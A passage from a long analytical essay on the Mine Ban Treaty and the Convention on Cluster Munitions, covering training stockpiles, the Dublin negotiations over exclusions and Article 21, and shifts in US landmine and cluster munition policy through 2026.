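Angola's case suggests that the parties will approve a timetable even when the state's own figures make it doubtful. Refusing an extension would not clear any mines, and it would put a government that is reporting its minefields in violation of the treaty. The procedure is useful mainly because each extension comes with a plan and yearly reporting, which let the parties see whether work is going on.

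### How many mines a party may keep for training

The treaty's "minimum number absolutely necessary" has led to a long dispute. ICBL-CMC lists 62 parties that keep live or inert mines for training, while the official report lists 58. One reason for the gap is that Cambodia says its training mines no longer meet the treaty's definition of a mine. These are some of the larger or more telling holdings in ICBL-CMC's survey:

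| State | Mines kept, latest figure | Used up in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Finland | 15,509 | 82 |
| Bangladesh | 12,050 | None, and none since 2013 |
| Sri Lanka | 6,121 | 2,304 |
| Sweden | 5,041 | 120 |
| Yemen | 3,760 | None, and none since 2008 |
| Cambodia | 1,056 | 408 |

Campaigners argue that a state which keeps thousands of mines for years without using any is really keeping a stockpile. Burundi, Cabo Verde and Togo have never reported using one. Finland used some, but at its 2024 rate its supply would have lasted 189 years.

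Governments can reply that deminers need real mines to test detectors and practise disposal, and that demand varies from year to year. Some training uses up mines quickly, as in Sri Lanka and Cambodia. But 100 parties keep no mines, including 45 that once had them. Angola has hundreds of minefields, yet in 2024 it disposed of its last 511 training mines, which had deteriorated in storage. Afghanistan is also heavily mined and keeps only inert mines.

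The training mines total about 110,000, or 0.2% of the number that parties have destroyed. They matter mainly when a state's intentions change. Finland left the treaty in January 2026 and plans to lay mines along its border with Russia. That border is more than 1,300 kilometres long, so Finland's training mines would provide about a dozen per kilometre. They would make a poor barrier, but Finland already had live mines when the ban ended.

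In 2024 the parties agreed to review their holdings every year and destroy any surplus. If a state gives no information for two years in a row, the treaty's president is now supposed to contact it. Neither measure sets a number for the "minimum".

### The annual reports

Other members' only official information about these mines comes from the states that hold them. In 2025, only 79 of the 163 parties (48%) required to file an annual report had done so. Barbados last reported in 2003, and Tuvalu's first report has been due since August 2012.

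These gaps are less serious than they look, because 49 parties have no remaining duty except to report. Of the 34 still clearing mines, 26 filed reports. The eight that did not were Burkina Faso, Cyprus, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Eritrea, Ethiopia, Niger, Nigeria and Palestine, several of which are at war or fighting insurgents. ICBL-CMC fills some of the gaps with its own yearly survey, though its researchers have no right to enter depots.

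### Late destruction and continued use

A state that deferred the Geneva protocol's standards could go on laying substandard mines in the meantime. A party to the Mine Ban Treaty may not lay any anti-personnel mines, even if it has missed its deadline or received three extensions. Greece has been in breach of Article 4 since 2008, but it has not been allowed to use the mines it failed to destroy. A party gains no lawful military benefit from missing its deadline, so it has less reason to delay on purpose.

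Undestroyed mines are a weakness because an army can lay them in a crisis, even illegally. In 2022, after allegations that Ukrainian forces had used PFM mines against Russia, campaigners asked Ukraine to confirm that it still controlled its stock and would not use it in combat (Human Rights Watch, *ICBL Statement Stockpile Destruction Mine Ban Treaty 20th Meeting States Parties*, 2022). ICBL-CMC found growing signs of Ukrainian mine use in 2024 and 2025, though the scale was unclear. By then Ukraine was also receiving American mines, and volunteers there were making others with 3D printers, so destroying the PFMs by 2010 would have removed only the quickest source of mines. In July 2025 Ukraine declared the treaty suspended.

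Mines left in the ground can also make it harder to tell whether a country has laid new ones. In July 2025 Thailand accused Cambodia of laying mines along their disputed border, where explosions had injured Thai soldiers. Cambodia denied it and blamed mines left over from earlier wars. Both countries are parties to the treaty and are still clearing their territory. In December the other parties noted the two governments' views without deciding between them. Cambodia's extension gave it no right to lay mines, but if the border had already been cleared, Cambodia could not have blamed old mines for the explosions.

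## The Convention on Cluster Munitions: exclusions, deadlines and joint operations with non-members

The governments that banned cluster munitions in 2008 took much of their text from the Mine Ban Treaty but conceded more to countries that owned the weapons. They left some advanced munitions out of the ban, gave parties eight years instead of four to destroy their stocks, and allowed members to fight alongside allies that still used cluster munitions. Like the Oslo conference of 1997, they allowed no transition period in which new parties could keep using the weapons.

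The process began in Oslo in February 2007, when 46 governments promised to conclude a treaty by the end of 2008. They included users and producers of cluster munitions such as France, Germany and Britain, according to the Acronym Institute, a British disarmament research group. The governments agreed to ban cluster munitions that cause "unacceptable harm to civilians", so they could still argue that some types did not. Delegates settled the text at Croke Park stadium in Dublin between 19 and 30 May 2008. The United States, Russia and China did not take part. The Irish chairman, Dáithí O'Ceallaigh, assigned most of the difficult subjects to individual diplomats, who consulted the delegations and drafted compromises.

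### The exclusion in Article 2(2)(c)

Article 2(2)(c), the most disputed exclusion from the convention's definition of a cluster munition, exempts only weapons that meet all five of its criteria. Delegates argued over these criteria on 26 May, according to the Dublin Diplomatic Conference's *Summary Record of Eleventh Session of the Committee of the Whole* (2008).

1. The weapon contains fewer than ten submunitions. A low number limits the area that one shell or bomb can strike and the duds it can leave behind. Spain called the figure arbitrary.
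2. Each submunition weighs more than four kilograms. Norway proposed this, and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) thought it would stop states from getting round the limit on numbers by other means. Most submunitions in armies' stocks weighed far less.
3. Each submunition can detect and engage a single target object. An ordinary submunition explodes wherever it lands, whereas this one needs a sensor that can pick out a tank, for example. An earlier draft used the term "point target", which Morocco found too vague.
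4. Each submunition has an electronic self-destruction mechanism, separate from the main fuse, that blows it up if the fuse fails.
5. Each submunition has an electronic self-deactivating feature, as a backup in case both the fuse and the self-destruction mechanism fail.

None of the five sets a maximum failure rate. The conference's *Proposal by Slovakia for the amendment of Article 2* (2008) would have exempted a cluster munition with any number of submunitions, provided they failed no more than 1% of the time and had a self-destruct or similar feature. A failure rate depends on who runs the tests and on what kind of ground, whereas anyone who opens a weapon can count and weigh its submunitions.

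The criteria fit a small class of anti-tank weapons, including the German SMArt 155 and the Franco-Swedish BONUS. Both are artillery shells that release two submunitions, which scan the ground for a vehicle as they fall. The American CBU-105 bomb also uses sensors, but it carries 40 warheads, so the convention prohibits it. A party may keep building, selling and firing any weapon that meets all five criteria.

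Eight states, including Mexico, Lebanon and Costa Rica, formally proposed deleting the exclusion. The best argument for deleting it was the lack of evidence that the exempted weapons would not harm civilians the way earlier ones had. Laos, Venezuela and the Democratic Republic of the Congo wanted proof of this, and Austria objected to abstract criteria for weapons whose effects nobody yet knew. Spain and Argentina complained that the text favoured particular technologies. Some of the exclusion's supporters owned weapons that it would exempt. France, for example, warned against banning weapons whose "intrinsic nature" did not justify a ban, while announcing that it would withdraw its M26 rockets, which made up more than 80% of its cluster munitions.

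Canada replied that not every existing or future cluster munition was inherently indiscriminate. The ICRC distinguished cluster munitions from landmines. It said that submunitions were not designed to fail on impact or to target civilians, and that the problem was particular characteristics that a treaty could describe. Australia added that armies would still have targets to hit after a ban and might develop worse weapons to hit them.

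The ICRC's distinction is a fair reason for having an exclusion, but it does not meet the demand for evidence. Austria, Malta and the ICRC itself suggested that states should report on how exempted weapons performed, but the final text does not require this. Article 7 requires reports only on cluster munitions, and the definition of that term does not cover the exempted weapons.

The exclusion was narrow enough for most critics to accept. O'Ceallaigh told delegates that the definition prohibited every cluster munition ever used in armed conflict. Simon Conway of the Cluster Munition Coalition, which had campaigned for a total ban, said the same in The Daily Star's *Cluster Bombs Ban text agreed after British move*.

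A separate exclusion covers munitions designed exclusively for air defence. It attracted less debate, although it sets no limit on number or weight. It had come up in informal talks the week before. Several delegations asked what it was for, and both Norway and the ICRC doubted that it was needed, but it stayed in the text.

Governments in the consensus forum were meanwhile drafting a protocol based on the weapons' age. It would have banned cluster munitions made before 1 January 1980 and allowed a delay of up to 12 years for some newer ones, according to Greens/EFA's *banning cluster munitions*, a European Parliament text. The draft would have let states keep much of the world's existing stock, which the Dublin criteria did not.

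### The transition period that three states proposed

The *Proposal by Germany for the amendment of Article 18* (2008), the *Proposal by Switzerland for additional text* (2008) and the *Proposal by Slovakia for additional text* (2008) would each have let parties keep using some cluster munitions for a time.

| Proposal | Longest period | Munitions covered | Permitted use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | Number of years left blank | A limited number of types, accurate and reliable, with a self-destruct or similar feature | Any use that complied with the laws of war |
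| Switzerland | Number of years left blank | Only those with a self-destruct or similar feature | Training, self-defence or last resort |
| Slovakia | 12 years after the state joined | Any | "Only when strictly necessary" |

Germany and Switzerland would have banned transfers during the period. Germany also wanted each state to declare the types and quantities it was keeping and the date it would take them out of service.

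Switzerland had spent about 600 million francs on cluster munitions in recent years, Swissinfo reported, and it owned the M85, a self-destructing type with a stated failure rate of 1 to 2%. The M85 did not qualify for the Article 2(2)(c) exclusion because it is a small bomblet with no sensor, so Switzerland could have kept using it only under a transition period.

On the first day, Argentina, Venezuela and Malta accepted that states needed time to destroy their stocks but objected to letting them use the weapons in the meantime, according to the *Summary Record of First Session of the Committee of the Whole* (2008). Indonesia thought that any delay in the basic prohibitions contradicted the spirit of the convention. The *Summary Record of Ninth Session of the Committee of the Whole* (2008) reports that the two sides were still far from agreement by 23 May, and that O'Ceallaigh asked Germany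 to look for common ground.

Three days later, Germany reported that the split was mainly between states that had cluster munitions and states that did not. Supporters of a delay argued that it would lead more countries to join at the start, and that these countries would then take on every other duty, including helping victims. Germany thought a compromise was possible and suggested a "phasing out" period shorter than the time allowed for destroying stocks, with use restricted to exceptional circumstances such as territorial defence.

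O'Ceallaigh took the question into private talks. On 28 May he presented the whole treaty as a package, with no transition period for use. The *Summary Record of Sixteenth Session of the Committee of the Whole* (2008) gives no reason for his choice, but by then the owners of cluster munitions had less to lose from an immediate ban. France had given up most of its stock, and Britain's prime minister announced that day that Britain was withdrawing all its cluster munitions from service immediately. The owners had also won the technical exclusion, a longer deadline for destruction and a clause on joint operations. New Zealand praised O'Ceallaigh's "fortitude" in resisting a transition period, and Germany called the package the best compromise available.

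The three states that had proposed the idea, Germany, Switzerland and Slovakia, all joined the convention later despite the refusal. The United States had walked out over a similar refusal in 1997, but it planned to use its mines against a particular army in Korea, whereas none of these three countries expected to need cluster munitions so soon.

### Deadlines and what parties have destroyed

The draft presented in Dublin gave parties six years to destroy their stocks. Britain asked for ten, and campaigners warned that such a long deadline would encourage delay. The final text allowed eight. A party can ask for up to four more years and, "in exceptional circumstances", for further extensions of up to four years each. It must submit a plan and an expected yearly rate of destruction at least nine months before the meeting where the parties will decide on its request. The other parties may grant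 less time than it wants and may set benchmarks. From the start, a party must separate its cluster munitions from the munitions its forces use and mark them for destruction.

Negotiators extended the deadline for clearing land from five years in the draft to ten. A party can ask for repeated extensions of up to five years each. If someone fires cluster munitions onto a party's territory after it joins, the party has ten years from the end of active hostilities to clear them.

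Stockpile destruction has gone well. Cluster Munition Monitor's *Major Findings* (2025), part of ICBL-CMC's yearly survey, reports that 42 parties have destroyed all their declared stocks, most recently Peru in December 2023. The total of 179 million submunitions destroyed depends on what states declare, and Cabo Verde, the Comoros, the Republic of the Congo, Guinea and Rwanda had not filed a first report by 2025. The total also excludes the stocks of non-members. Mines Action Canada reports that 18 countries still make cluster munitions or reserve the right to, and none of them is a party.

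Parties have also kept few cluster munitions for training. The convention repeats the Mine Ban Treaty's vague limit of the "minimum number absolutely necessary", although the Cluster Munition Coalition had asked delegates to put some parameters on record. The coalition argued that trainers did not need live submunitions, but Britain disagreed. Only six parties kept any live submunitions in 2025, and Germany had the largest holding, with 77 cluster munitions containing 4,851 submunitions. Parties may keep few partly because they must report every year how they have used the ones they keep and how they plan to use them.

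Clearance is slower. Eleven parties had finished by 2025, most recently Bosnia and Herzegovina in 2023, and another eleven still have contaminated land. Contaminated parties released 113.98 square kilometres in 2025, over 15% more than in 2024, according to Humanity & Inclusion's *2026 Monitor Warns of Growing Threats to Cluster Munition Ban* (2026). But clearance teams destroyed fewer remnants, 64,898 compared with 83,452 the year before. Most of the released land was in Laos. In the first half of 2025, Afghanistan, Chile, Lebanon, Mauritania and Somalia all asked for more time.

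### Article 21 and its two readings

Article 1 of the convention forbids a party to "assist, encourage or induce" anyone to do what the treaty prohibits. The ban on assistance worried countries that fight alongside the United States. A British soldier under fire might call for air support, see an American aircraft drop a cluster bomb, and face prosecution at home for helping. Diplomats called the issue interoperability, meaning the ability of different countries' forces to operate together.

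Japan said on the opening day that the success of the conference depended on solving the problem of joint operations with non-members. Britain warned that states would not sign a treaty that put their part in UN peacekeeping at risk. France's *Proposition par la France pour l'amendement de l'article 1* (2008) proposed a single sentence stating that nothing in the convention prevented military interoperability with non-members. Mexico and Honduras wanted no such clause. Campaigners pointed out that the Mine Ban Treaty also forbids assistance and has no clause on joint operations, and that its members had managed with national laws and declarations.

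Article 21 of the *Convention on Cluster Munitions* was the compromise on joint operations with non-members. Its first two paragraphs oblige parties to encourage non-members to join and to discourage them from using cluster munitions. The third provides that, "notwithstanding the provisions of Article 1", parties and their soldiers may engage in "military cooperation and operations" with non-members that might do things the convention prohibits for parties. Under the fourth, a party still may not develop, produce or acquire cluster munitions, may not "itself" stockpile, transfer or use them, and may not expressly request their use where it has exclusive control over the choice of munitions.

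On the broad reading, Article 21(3) suspends all of Article 1's prohibitions during joint operations, except those on the acts listed in Article 21(4). A party's officers could plan an attack, refuel the aircraft, or ask for a cluster strike if an ally had a say in choosing the weapon. Canada's 2014 law follows this reading and allows Canadian commanders to direct operations in which a non-member's forces may use cluster munitions.

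The wording solidly supports this view. According to the *Summary Record of Tenth Session of the Committee of the Whole* (2008), Argentina complained during the talks that the draft had grown from an exception to the ban on assistance into an exception to all of Article 1. The final text kept the wider exception. The rule on requests also supports this view, because there would be no reason to single out requests made with exclusive control over the munitions if every request for a cluster strike were already illegal.

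On the narrow reading, soldiers may take part in a joint operation, but knowingly helping with a cluster munition attack remains illegal, and the fourth paragraph only gives examples of what is forbidden. Iceland stated this view when the conference adopted the text, and the Cluster Munition Coalition had argued throughout that the clause should only protect soldiers from prosecution. One argument for this reading is that parties undertake in Article 1 "never under any circumstances" to assist with banned activities. Another is that a party that refuels the bombers can hardly claim to be making its "best efforts" to discourage cluster munition strikes.

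The broad reading fits the treaty's wording better for battlefield operations, where an officer may have no say over an ally's weapons, than for storage and transport, which a government can consider in advance and refuse.

### American stocks, Diego Garcia and transit through Germany

The draft that delegates discussed on 26 May would have allowed parties to "host" non-members that might engage in prohibited activities. The Cluster Munition Coalition objected, saying that the convention should not allow the stockpiling of American cluster munitions. Christine Schraner of Switzerland, the diplomat in charge of the subject, circulated a new draft on 27 May without a debate, according to the *Summary Record of Thirteenth Session of the Committee of the Whole* (2008). The word "host" does not appear in the final article. Its absence supports the narrow reading only slightly, because delegates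 may have rejected hosting or may have thought that "military cooperation" already covered it.

A host country probably has no duty to destroy an ally's cluster munitions, because the duty covers only stocks under its "jurisdiction and control". Nor does the host "itself" stockpile them. Letting them stay might still count as assistance, but on the broad reading Article 21 would permit it. Australia's 2012 law accordingly lets visiting forces from non-member states keep cluster munitions in the country. Norway and Britain were stricter in practice, and the United States removed its stocks from both. Leaked American cables indicated that it also had stocks in Germany, Italy, Japan and Spain.

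Diego Garcia, an Indian Ocean island then administered by Britain, has a large American base. In a May 2009 cable later published by WikiLeaks, US diplomats reported that British officials wanted American cluster munitions off all British territory, including the island, by 2013. They were willing to consider temporary storage for particular missions after that date, but suggested leaving this exception unsettled until Parliament had approved the convention, so that it would not complicate the debate. In 2010 Britain announced that no foreign stocks remained on its territory.

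Britain therefore sought to end a permanent American depot, although the broad reading would have allowed it to stay. The proposed exception, however, makes sense only if Article 21 permits some storage. Officials wanted to keep the exception from Parliament for the time being, which suggests that they expected others to contest the point.

Germany's case is harder to judge. Cluster Munition Monitor reports that some of the cluster munitions the United States sent to Ukraine between July 2023 and October 2024 crossed German territory. The convention bans transfer, which it says "involves, in addition to the physical movement" of the weapons into or from a country, the transfer of title to and control over them. If this definition requires both physical movement and a transfer of title and control, Germany transferred nothing, because it never owned the weapons.

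In Dublin, the Cluster Munition Coalition had told delegates that all states understood transfer to include transit. Germany spoke next and said that it was generally happy with the proposed definitions, without mentioning transit. Its silence is weak evidence that it agreed, especially as the Irish officer in charge of the definitions had just reported that states could not agree on the definition of transfer. Even the campaign's survey does not treat the shipments as a German transfer. It states that no party is known to have transferred cluster munitions except for permitted purposes.

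Germany could still have assisted another state's transfer. The broad reading of Article 21 excuses this as military cooperation with an ally. Under the narrow reading, Germany broke the convention if it knew what the shipments contained and let them through. The narrow reading is stronger here because no German soldiers were fighting alongside an ally that might use cluster munitions, so none needed the article's protection. Another party could request clarification under Article 8, and Germany would have 28 days to answer, but the article does not require the parties to reach a ruling.

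### Whether the clause was worth its cost

Article 21 probably helped to bring American allies into the convention. Germany called a clause on joint operations essential, the Netherlands said a solution was indispensable, and both joined, as did Britain, France, Canada, Australia, Japan and Italy. Germany and the Netherlands may have overstated their need, since governments do so in negotiations and most of these countries had joined the Mine Ban Treaty without such a clause. But cluster munitions were a standard part of American artillery and air power, so allied troops were more likely to be involved in using them than in laying American mines.

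These allies' membership mattered because they owned so many of the weapons. By their own declarations, Germany, Britain and the Netherlands alone destroyed about 127 million of the 179 million submunitions. Not all of that destruction was due to the convention, let alone to one article, since Britain withdrew its stock from service before the text was final. The clause was also not enough for every ally. Finland, Poland, Romania and Türkiye never joined, and Lithuania left in 2025.

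Article 21 does not seem to have loosened the ban on members' own use. Cluster Munition Monitor had found no reports or allegations of new use by any party between 2008 and mid-2025. The drawback is that an ally can cite the article to justify a depot or convoy on a member's territory, which the duty to discourage use would otherwise weigh against. Britain's request to remove American stocks suggests that at least one close ally could have accepted a ban on permanent foreign depots. An explicit rule on storage and transit might therefore have closed much of this gap while still protecting soldiers in joint operations.

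## The United States outside both bans, 1997 to 2026

By the end of 2010, Britain, Germany and many other American allies had joined both bans. The United States joined neither and kept stocks of anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions, but its forces have hardly used the mines since 1991 or the cluster munitions since 2003. Under Barack Obama and Joe Biden, American landmine policy came close to the terms of the mine ban treaty, which Bill Clinton had declined to sign. Donald Trump reversed both presidents' policies.

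### Landmine policy from Clinton to Trump

In 1996, before the Oslo talks, Clinton ended American use of persistent mines, which have no self-destruct or self-deactivation features, everywhere except the demilitarised zone between the two Koreas, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Anti-Personnel Landmine Use Policy* (2024). After the talks, he set a goal of joining the treaty in 2006.

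George W. Bush dropped that goal. His February 2004 policy allowed persistent mines only in the demilitarised zone, and only until the end of 2010. American forces could still use non-persistent mines in any country.

Obama went much further. In June 2014, his delegation told a conference of the treaty's members in Mozambique that the United States would no longer make or buy anti-personnel mines, even to replace expired ones. That September, he ruled out using them outside the Korean Peninsula. *Hagel Supports Changes to U.S. Policy on Landmines* (DoD News, 2014) reported that the Pentagon would also begin destroying the mines not required for South Korea's defence.

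Trump cancelled Obama's policy in January 2020, after a review that his first defence secretary, James Mattis, had ordered. The White House argued that the limits could put American troops at "a severe disadvantage". Biden left Trump's policy in place for 17 months, then restored most of Obama's in June 2022. Trump reversed Biden's policy in December 2025.

| Policy | Where forces could use persistent mines | Where forces could use non-persistent mines | Joining the treaty |
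|---|---|---|---|
| Clinton, 1996 | Korean demilitarised zone | Anywhere | Goal for 2006, set after Oslo |
| Bush, 2004 | Korean demilitarised zone until 2010, then nowhere | Anywhere | Goal dropped |
| Obama, 2014 | Nowhere | Korean Peninsula | Eventual goal |
| Trump, 2020 | Nowhere | Anywhere | Rejected |
| Biden, 2022 | Nowhere | Korean Peninsula | Eventual goal |
| Trump, 2025 | Nowhere | Anywhere | Not mentioned |

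The United States therefore adopted as national policy the Korean exemption that the Oslo conference had refused, although its terms changed. Clinton and Bush allowed mines that stay live indefinitely in one strip of Korea, while Obama and Biden allowed only mines that expire, but anywhere on the peninsula. The Obama and Biden rule against using mines outside the peninsula was in force for less than nine of the 28 years between Oslo and December 2025.

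### The argument for exempting Korea

Clinton had defended the Korean exemption on military grounds, but by 2022 the official argument was a legal one. South Korean forces have been responsible for the mines in and near the demilitarised zone since October 1991, and the United States maintains no minefields anywhere, according to *United States*, a country profile from ICBL-CMC's Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor. The Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, concludes that the Korean minefields do not prevent the United States from joining the treaty.

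Stanley Brown, a State Department official, answered for the Biden administration that the treaty's ban on assisting others would stop the United States from meeting its defence commitments to South Korea. In a war, an American general would command South Korean troops through the two countries' joint command, and those troops would be free to lay mines.

Brown identified a real legal difficulty, but it does not explain why American forces needed their own mines. If read broadly, a clause like Article 21 of the cluster munition ban would have let an American general command South Korean troops without any exemption for American weapons. Many retired officers, including some who had commanded forces in South Korea, also thought anti-personnel mines would have little or no military value there.

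The exemption also made it hard to check the promise to destroy surplus mines. Brown put the American stockpile at about 3 million but did not say how many were needed to defend South Korea, so nobody outside the government could tell how many the United States had promised to destroy.

### Three million mines and their batteries

The United States declared about 10.4 million anti-personnel mines in 2002 and just over 3 million in 2014. As of 2010, much of this apparent cut had come from moving mines into other categories rather than destroying them. A Pentagon document from that year lists 3.3 million mines in usable stocks and another 7.2 million in other categories, most of them apparently awaiting disposal. The total, 10.5 million, is slightly more than the United States declared in 2002.

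An Army plant in Oklahoma began taking apart artillery-delivered mines in December 2004 and was due to finish by June 2018. Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor could not confirm whether it met that date. A contractor in Texas was due to destroy other types by June 2020. In 2022, eight years after Obama promised to reduce the stockpile, the official count of usable mines was still about 3 million.

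Obama's ban on buying mines might have achieved more. Most of the American mines depend on batteries with a shelf life of 36 years, and manufacturers made the last of them in 1997, so the stockpile should become unusable by about 2033. Obama's policy ruled out new mines and new batteries. If later presidents had kept it, the United States would have run out of working anti-personnel mines without destroying any.

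### Mines for Ukraine

After Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, the United States at first sent Ukraine only Claymore mines, which the treaty allows when a soldier sets them off by command with the target in view. Biden's policy of June 2022 ruled out transfers of anti-personnel mines except for detection, removal and destruction. It also repeated the treaty's wording against assisting, encouraging or inducing others to break the treaty's rules.

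On 20 November 2024, with that policy still in force, Secretary of State Antony Blinken announced that the United States would send Ukraine non-persistent anti-personnel mines. Defence Secretary Lloyd Austin said that Russian infantry were advancing on foot ahead of their armoured vehicles, and that Ukraine needed the mines to stop them. The Pentagon announced a second shipment on 2 December.

The decision to send antipersonnel mines to Ukraine violated the administration's own policy, as the Stimson Center said, and helped Ukraine break the Mine Ban Treaty. According to FCNL, a Quaker lobbying group, it also ended a 32-year American ban on exporting such mines.

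Supporters of the transfer argued that self-destructing mines were safer for civilians. The Stimson Center replied that these mines were nearly 30 years old and that their failure rates were unpredictable and often unknown. Age may reduce one danger, since a mine with a dead battery should no longer go off when someone steps on it. But it still contains explosive, and a farmer who finds one cannot tell whether the battery is dead.

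Biden did not repeal his policy before departing from it, and it formally remained in force for another year.

### The memorandum of 2 December 2025

Trump then rescinded Biden's policy. Pete Hegseth ordered a review in a memorandum to the armed forces from the Department of War (2025), as the administration now calls the Pentagon. The memorandum also listed what he expected from the final policy and included an interim policy that took effect immediately.

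The interim policy sets no "express geographic limitations" on American forces' use of non-persistent mines. Combatant commanders, the senior officers who run American operations in each part of the world, can approve their use "in major contingencies or other exceptional circumstances". They must tell Hegseth as soon as practicable after giving approval, but do not need his permission first. The 2020 policy used the same formula.

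The armed forces may again develop, produce and buy anti-personnel mines if the mines are non-persistent. They are to dispose only of inoperable or unsafe mines. This ends the promise to destroy all mines not needed in Korea.

The two remaining limits are that American forces may not use persistent mines and that every mine must be designed to self-destruct within 30 days of being armed and laid, with self-deactivation as a backup. The interim policy sets no maximum failure rate of its own.

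| | Amended Protocol II | US interim policy, December 2025 | Mine Ban Treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-persistent anti-personnel mines | Allowed | Allowed | Prohibited |
| Persistent anti-personnel mines | Allowed in fenced, marked and guarded minefields | Prohibited, except for training | Prohibited, except for training |
| Persistent anti-tank mines laid by soldiers | Allowed | Prohibited, except for training | Not covered |
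| Destruction of existing stocks | Not required | Only inoperable or unsafe mines | Required within four years |

American policy is therefore stricter than the protocol and, on anti-tank mines, stricter than the Mine Ban Treaty. It also uses the treaty's wording on how many mines an army may keep for training.

Hegseth argued that mines channel an attacking army into places where American firepower can destroy it with fewer troops and munitions. Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association, replied that land warfare had changed and that the United States faced no threat that made mines useful on balance. Patrick Leahy, the former senator who wrote the law against exporting mines, said that the policy encouraged other nations to adopt the same one.

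The old Korea-only limit was a presidential policy, although the Daily Herald's *Hegseth reverses land mine policy to allow use of controversial weapon*, a Washington Post story that first revealed the memorandum, described it as domestic legislation. Trump could therefore cancel it without a vote in Congress or notice to other governments. If the United States had won an exemption for Korea in Oslo and joined the treaty, it would have been bound everywhere else, and a president who wanted to use mines elsewhere would have had to withdraw, give six months' notice and explain the reasons to the other members.

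### After the review: mines in Iran

The review was due to recommend a new policy by 2 March 2026, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published one. The interim policy applies until Hegseth signs a replacement. FCNL's *Understanding Landmines*, which covers events up to at least March 2026, describes the December change as current policy. It also again lists the United States among the countries that develop, produce or acquire anti-personnel mines. This listing reflects the new permission, since no order for such mines is publicly known.

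On 26 March 2026, photographs from a village near Shiraz in southern Iran appeared to show American BLU-91/B anti-tank mines. Four munitions experts identified them for the Washington Post, whose story The Philadelphia Inquirer ran as *Iran images appear to show land mines scattered by U.S. forces* (2026). Aircraft drop these mines from a system called Gator, and no other party to the war is known to have it. The village is about three miles from a ballistic missile site, so the mines may have been meant to keep mobile launchers away. Iran's state news agency reported at least one death. The American military command for the region declined to comment.

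If American forces dropped the mines, it was the first known American use of scatterable anti-tank mines since 1991. The Mine Ban Treaty does not prohibit anti-tank mines, even for its members. But Gator bombs usually scatter anti-personnel mines as well, 15 or 22 per bomb in the types that Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor lists. Clinton tried to protect mixed systems of this kind in 1997.

The photographs show no anti-personnel mines, which could mean that the Air Force left them out. The photographs are weak evidence of this, because the journalist who took some of them saw only four mines, and a dispenser scatters dozens. In its *Letter to Secretary Hegseth on US Landmines in Iran* (2026), Human Rights Watch asked whether the United States had used anti-personnel mines in Iran, whether it had warned civilians and what its current landmine policy was, and requested an answer by 17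 April.

### Cluster munitions: the 1% limit

In 2008, the year of the Dublin conference, the Pentagon adopted its own rule barring American forces from using, after 2018, any cluster munitions that left more than 1% of their submunitions unexploded. Slovakia proposed the same threshold in Dublin without success.

The rule gave the armed forces ten years to replace their stocks, but they did not. The United States said that only one of its cluster munitions, the CBU-105 bomb, met the limit, and the manufacturer, Textron, announced in 2016 that it would stop production. In November 2017, the Pentagon dropped the limit, thirteen months before it was to apply. The new policy allowed commanders to use less reliable types in extreme situations. The armed forces would keep their existing stocks until they had better replacements, with no deadline for getting them, as the Congressional Research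 Service's *Cluster Munitions* explains.

The reversal did not lead to any confirmed American use of cluster munitions. The United States last used them in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, apart from one attack in Yemen in 2009, according to Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *United States* profile on cluster munitions. It last budgeted money for new ones in 2007, before the ban existed, and after that made them only for foreign buyers. In 2016 it suspended deliveries to Saudi Arabia after evidence that the weapons had harmed civilians in Yemen.

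The old stocks proved useful once Ukraine ran short of ammunition. Human Rights Watch (2025) counted at least seven US announcements of cluster munition transfers to Ukraine between July 2023 and October 2024. An attempt in the House of Representatives to stop the transfers failed in July 2023 by 276 votes to 147. The Pentagon would have had few cluster munitions to send if it had met its own deadline and then destroyed the older types, as the convention requires of its parties.

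Ukraine may soon receive more cluster munitions with American permission. Türkiye has asked to transfer tens of thousands of old rockets, missiles and shells containing over 10 million submunitions, according to Human Rights Watch's *Türkiye Seeks to Transfer US Cluster Munitions to Ukraine* (2026). It needs American consent because it made some of them under American licences. Military Periscope's *Turkey Plans Heavy Artillery and Missile Transfer to Ukraine* (2026) lists 47,000 artillery shells of a type the US Army retired in 1994 and 2,524 M26 rockets, the model France gave up in Dublin. Congress had 15 days to object and did not. Talks on the sale continued afterwards, according to bne IntelliNews' *Ankara 'incompetence' exposes sensitive US arms sale to Ukraine*.

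The United States is also preparing to buy cluster munitions again. In September 2025 Israel signed a three-year contract to make them for the United States, according to Handicap International's *Wichtigste Erkenntnisse Streubomben-Monitor 2026* (2026), a German summary of the campaign's yearly survey. On 5 December, three days after Hegseth's memorandum, the US Army began looking for American companies able to make 30,000 XM1208 artillery shells a year, as the Center for International Policy's *Recommit to Restraint in U.S. Cluster Munitions Policy* reports. That month the United States voted for the first time against the annual UN resolution supporting the convention, and Russia cast the only other vote against it.

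The convention seems to have had little influence on American policy. The Pentagon adopted its 1% rule in the year of the ban, but the rule did not come from the treaty and lapsed before it took effect. The convention had a more tangible effect through allies, as Norway and Britain had American stocks removed from their territory.

### What held the United States back

Domestic law best explains the long halt in US mine exports. Between 1969 and 1992 the United States exported more than 5.6 million anti-personnel mines to 38 countries. Congress imposed a moratorium in October 1992, almost five years before the Oslo conference, and later extended it several times. The treaty therefore cannot have started the halt, though it may have made the extensions easier.

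The United States ratified Amended Protocol II in May 1999, and Hegseth's interim policy cites it for the rules on detectable and self-destructing mines, warnings to civilians and records of minefields. Trump could not cancel those duties with a memorandum. The United States more likely gave up persistent mines altogether because its armed forces had a substitute than because of the protocol, which allows persistent mines inside guarded minefields. The Army last bought persistent mines in 1990, and most mines in the later stockpile self-destruct.

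Long-lived mines also endangered the army that laid them. Alfred Gray, a former commandant of the Marine Corps, said in 1995 that "we kill more Americans with our own mines than we do anyone else," according to FCNL.

The reason American forces stopped using even self-destructing mines is less clear. They used 117,634 mines in Iraq and Kuwait in 1991 but no anti-personnel mines when they invaded Iraq in 2003, although the protocol would have allowed self-destructing ones. They used cluster munitions in 2003, when no treaty yet banned them. This difference fits the view that the Mine Ban Treaty had made mines harder to use. But congressional auditors had reported in 2002 that the Pentagon could supply no data showing that its mines had affected the enemy in 1991, so commanders may have seen little use for them.

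Obama's decision in 2014 is better evidence of the treaty's influence, because it went against military advice. In March of that year, General Martin Dempsey, the country's highest-ranking officer, called anti-personnel mines "an important tool". The Heritage Foundation (2022), a conservative think tank that opposed the restrictions, notes that studies by the National Research Council and NATO had also found the mines valuable. Six months after Dempsey's statement, Obama restricted the mines, adopted the treaty's wording and made joining the treaty an official aim.

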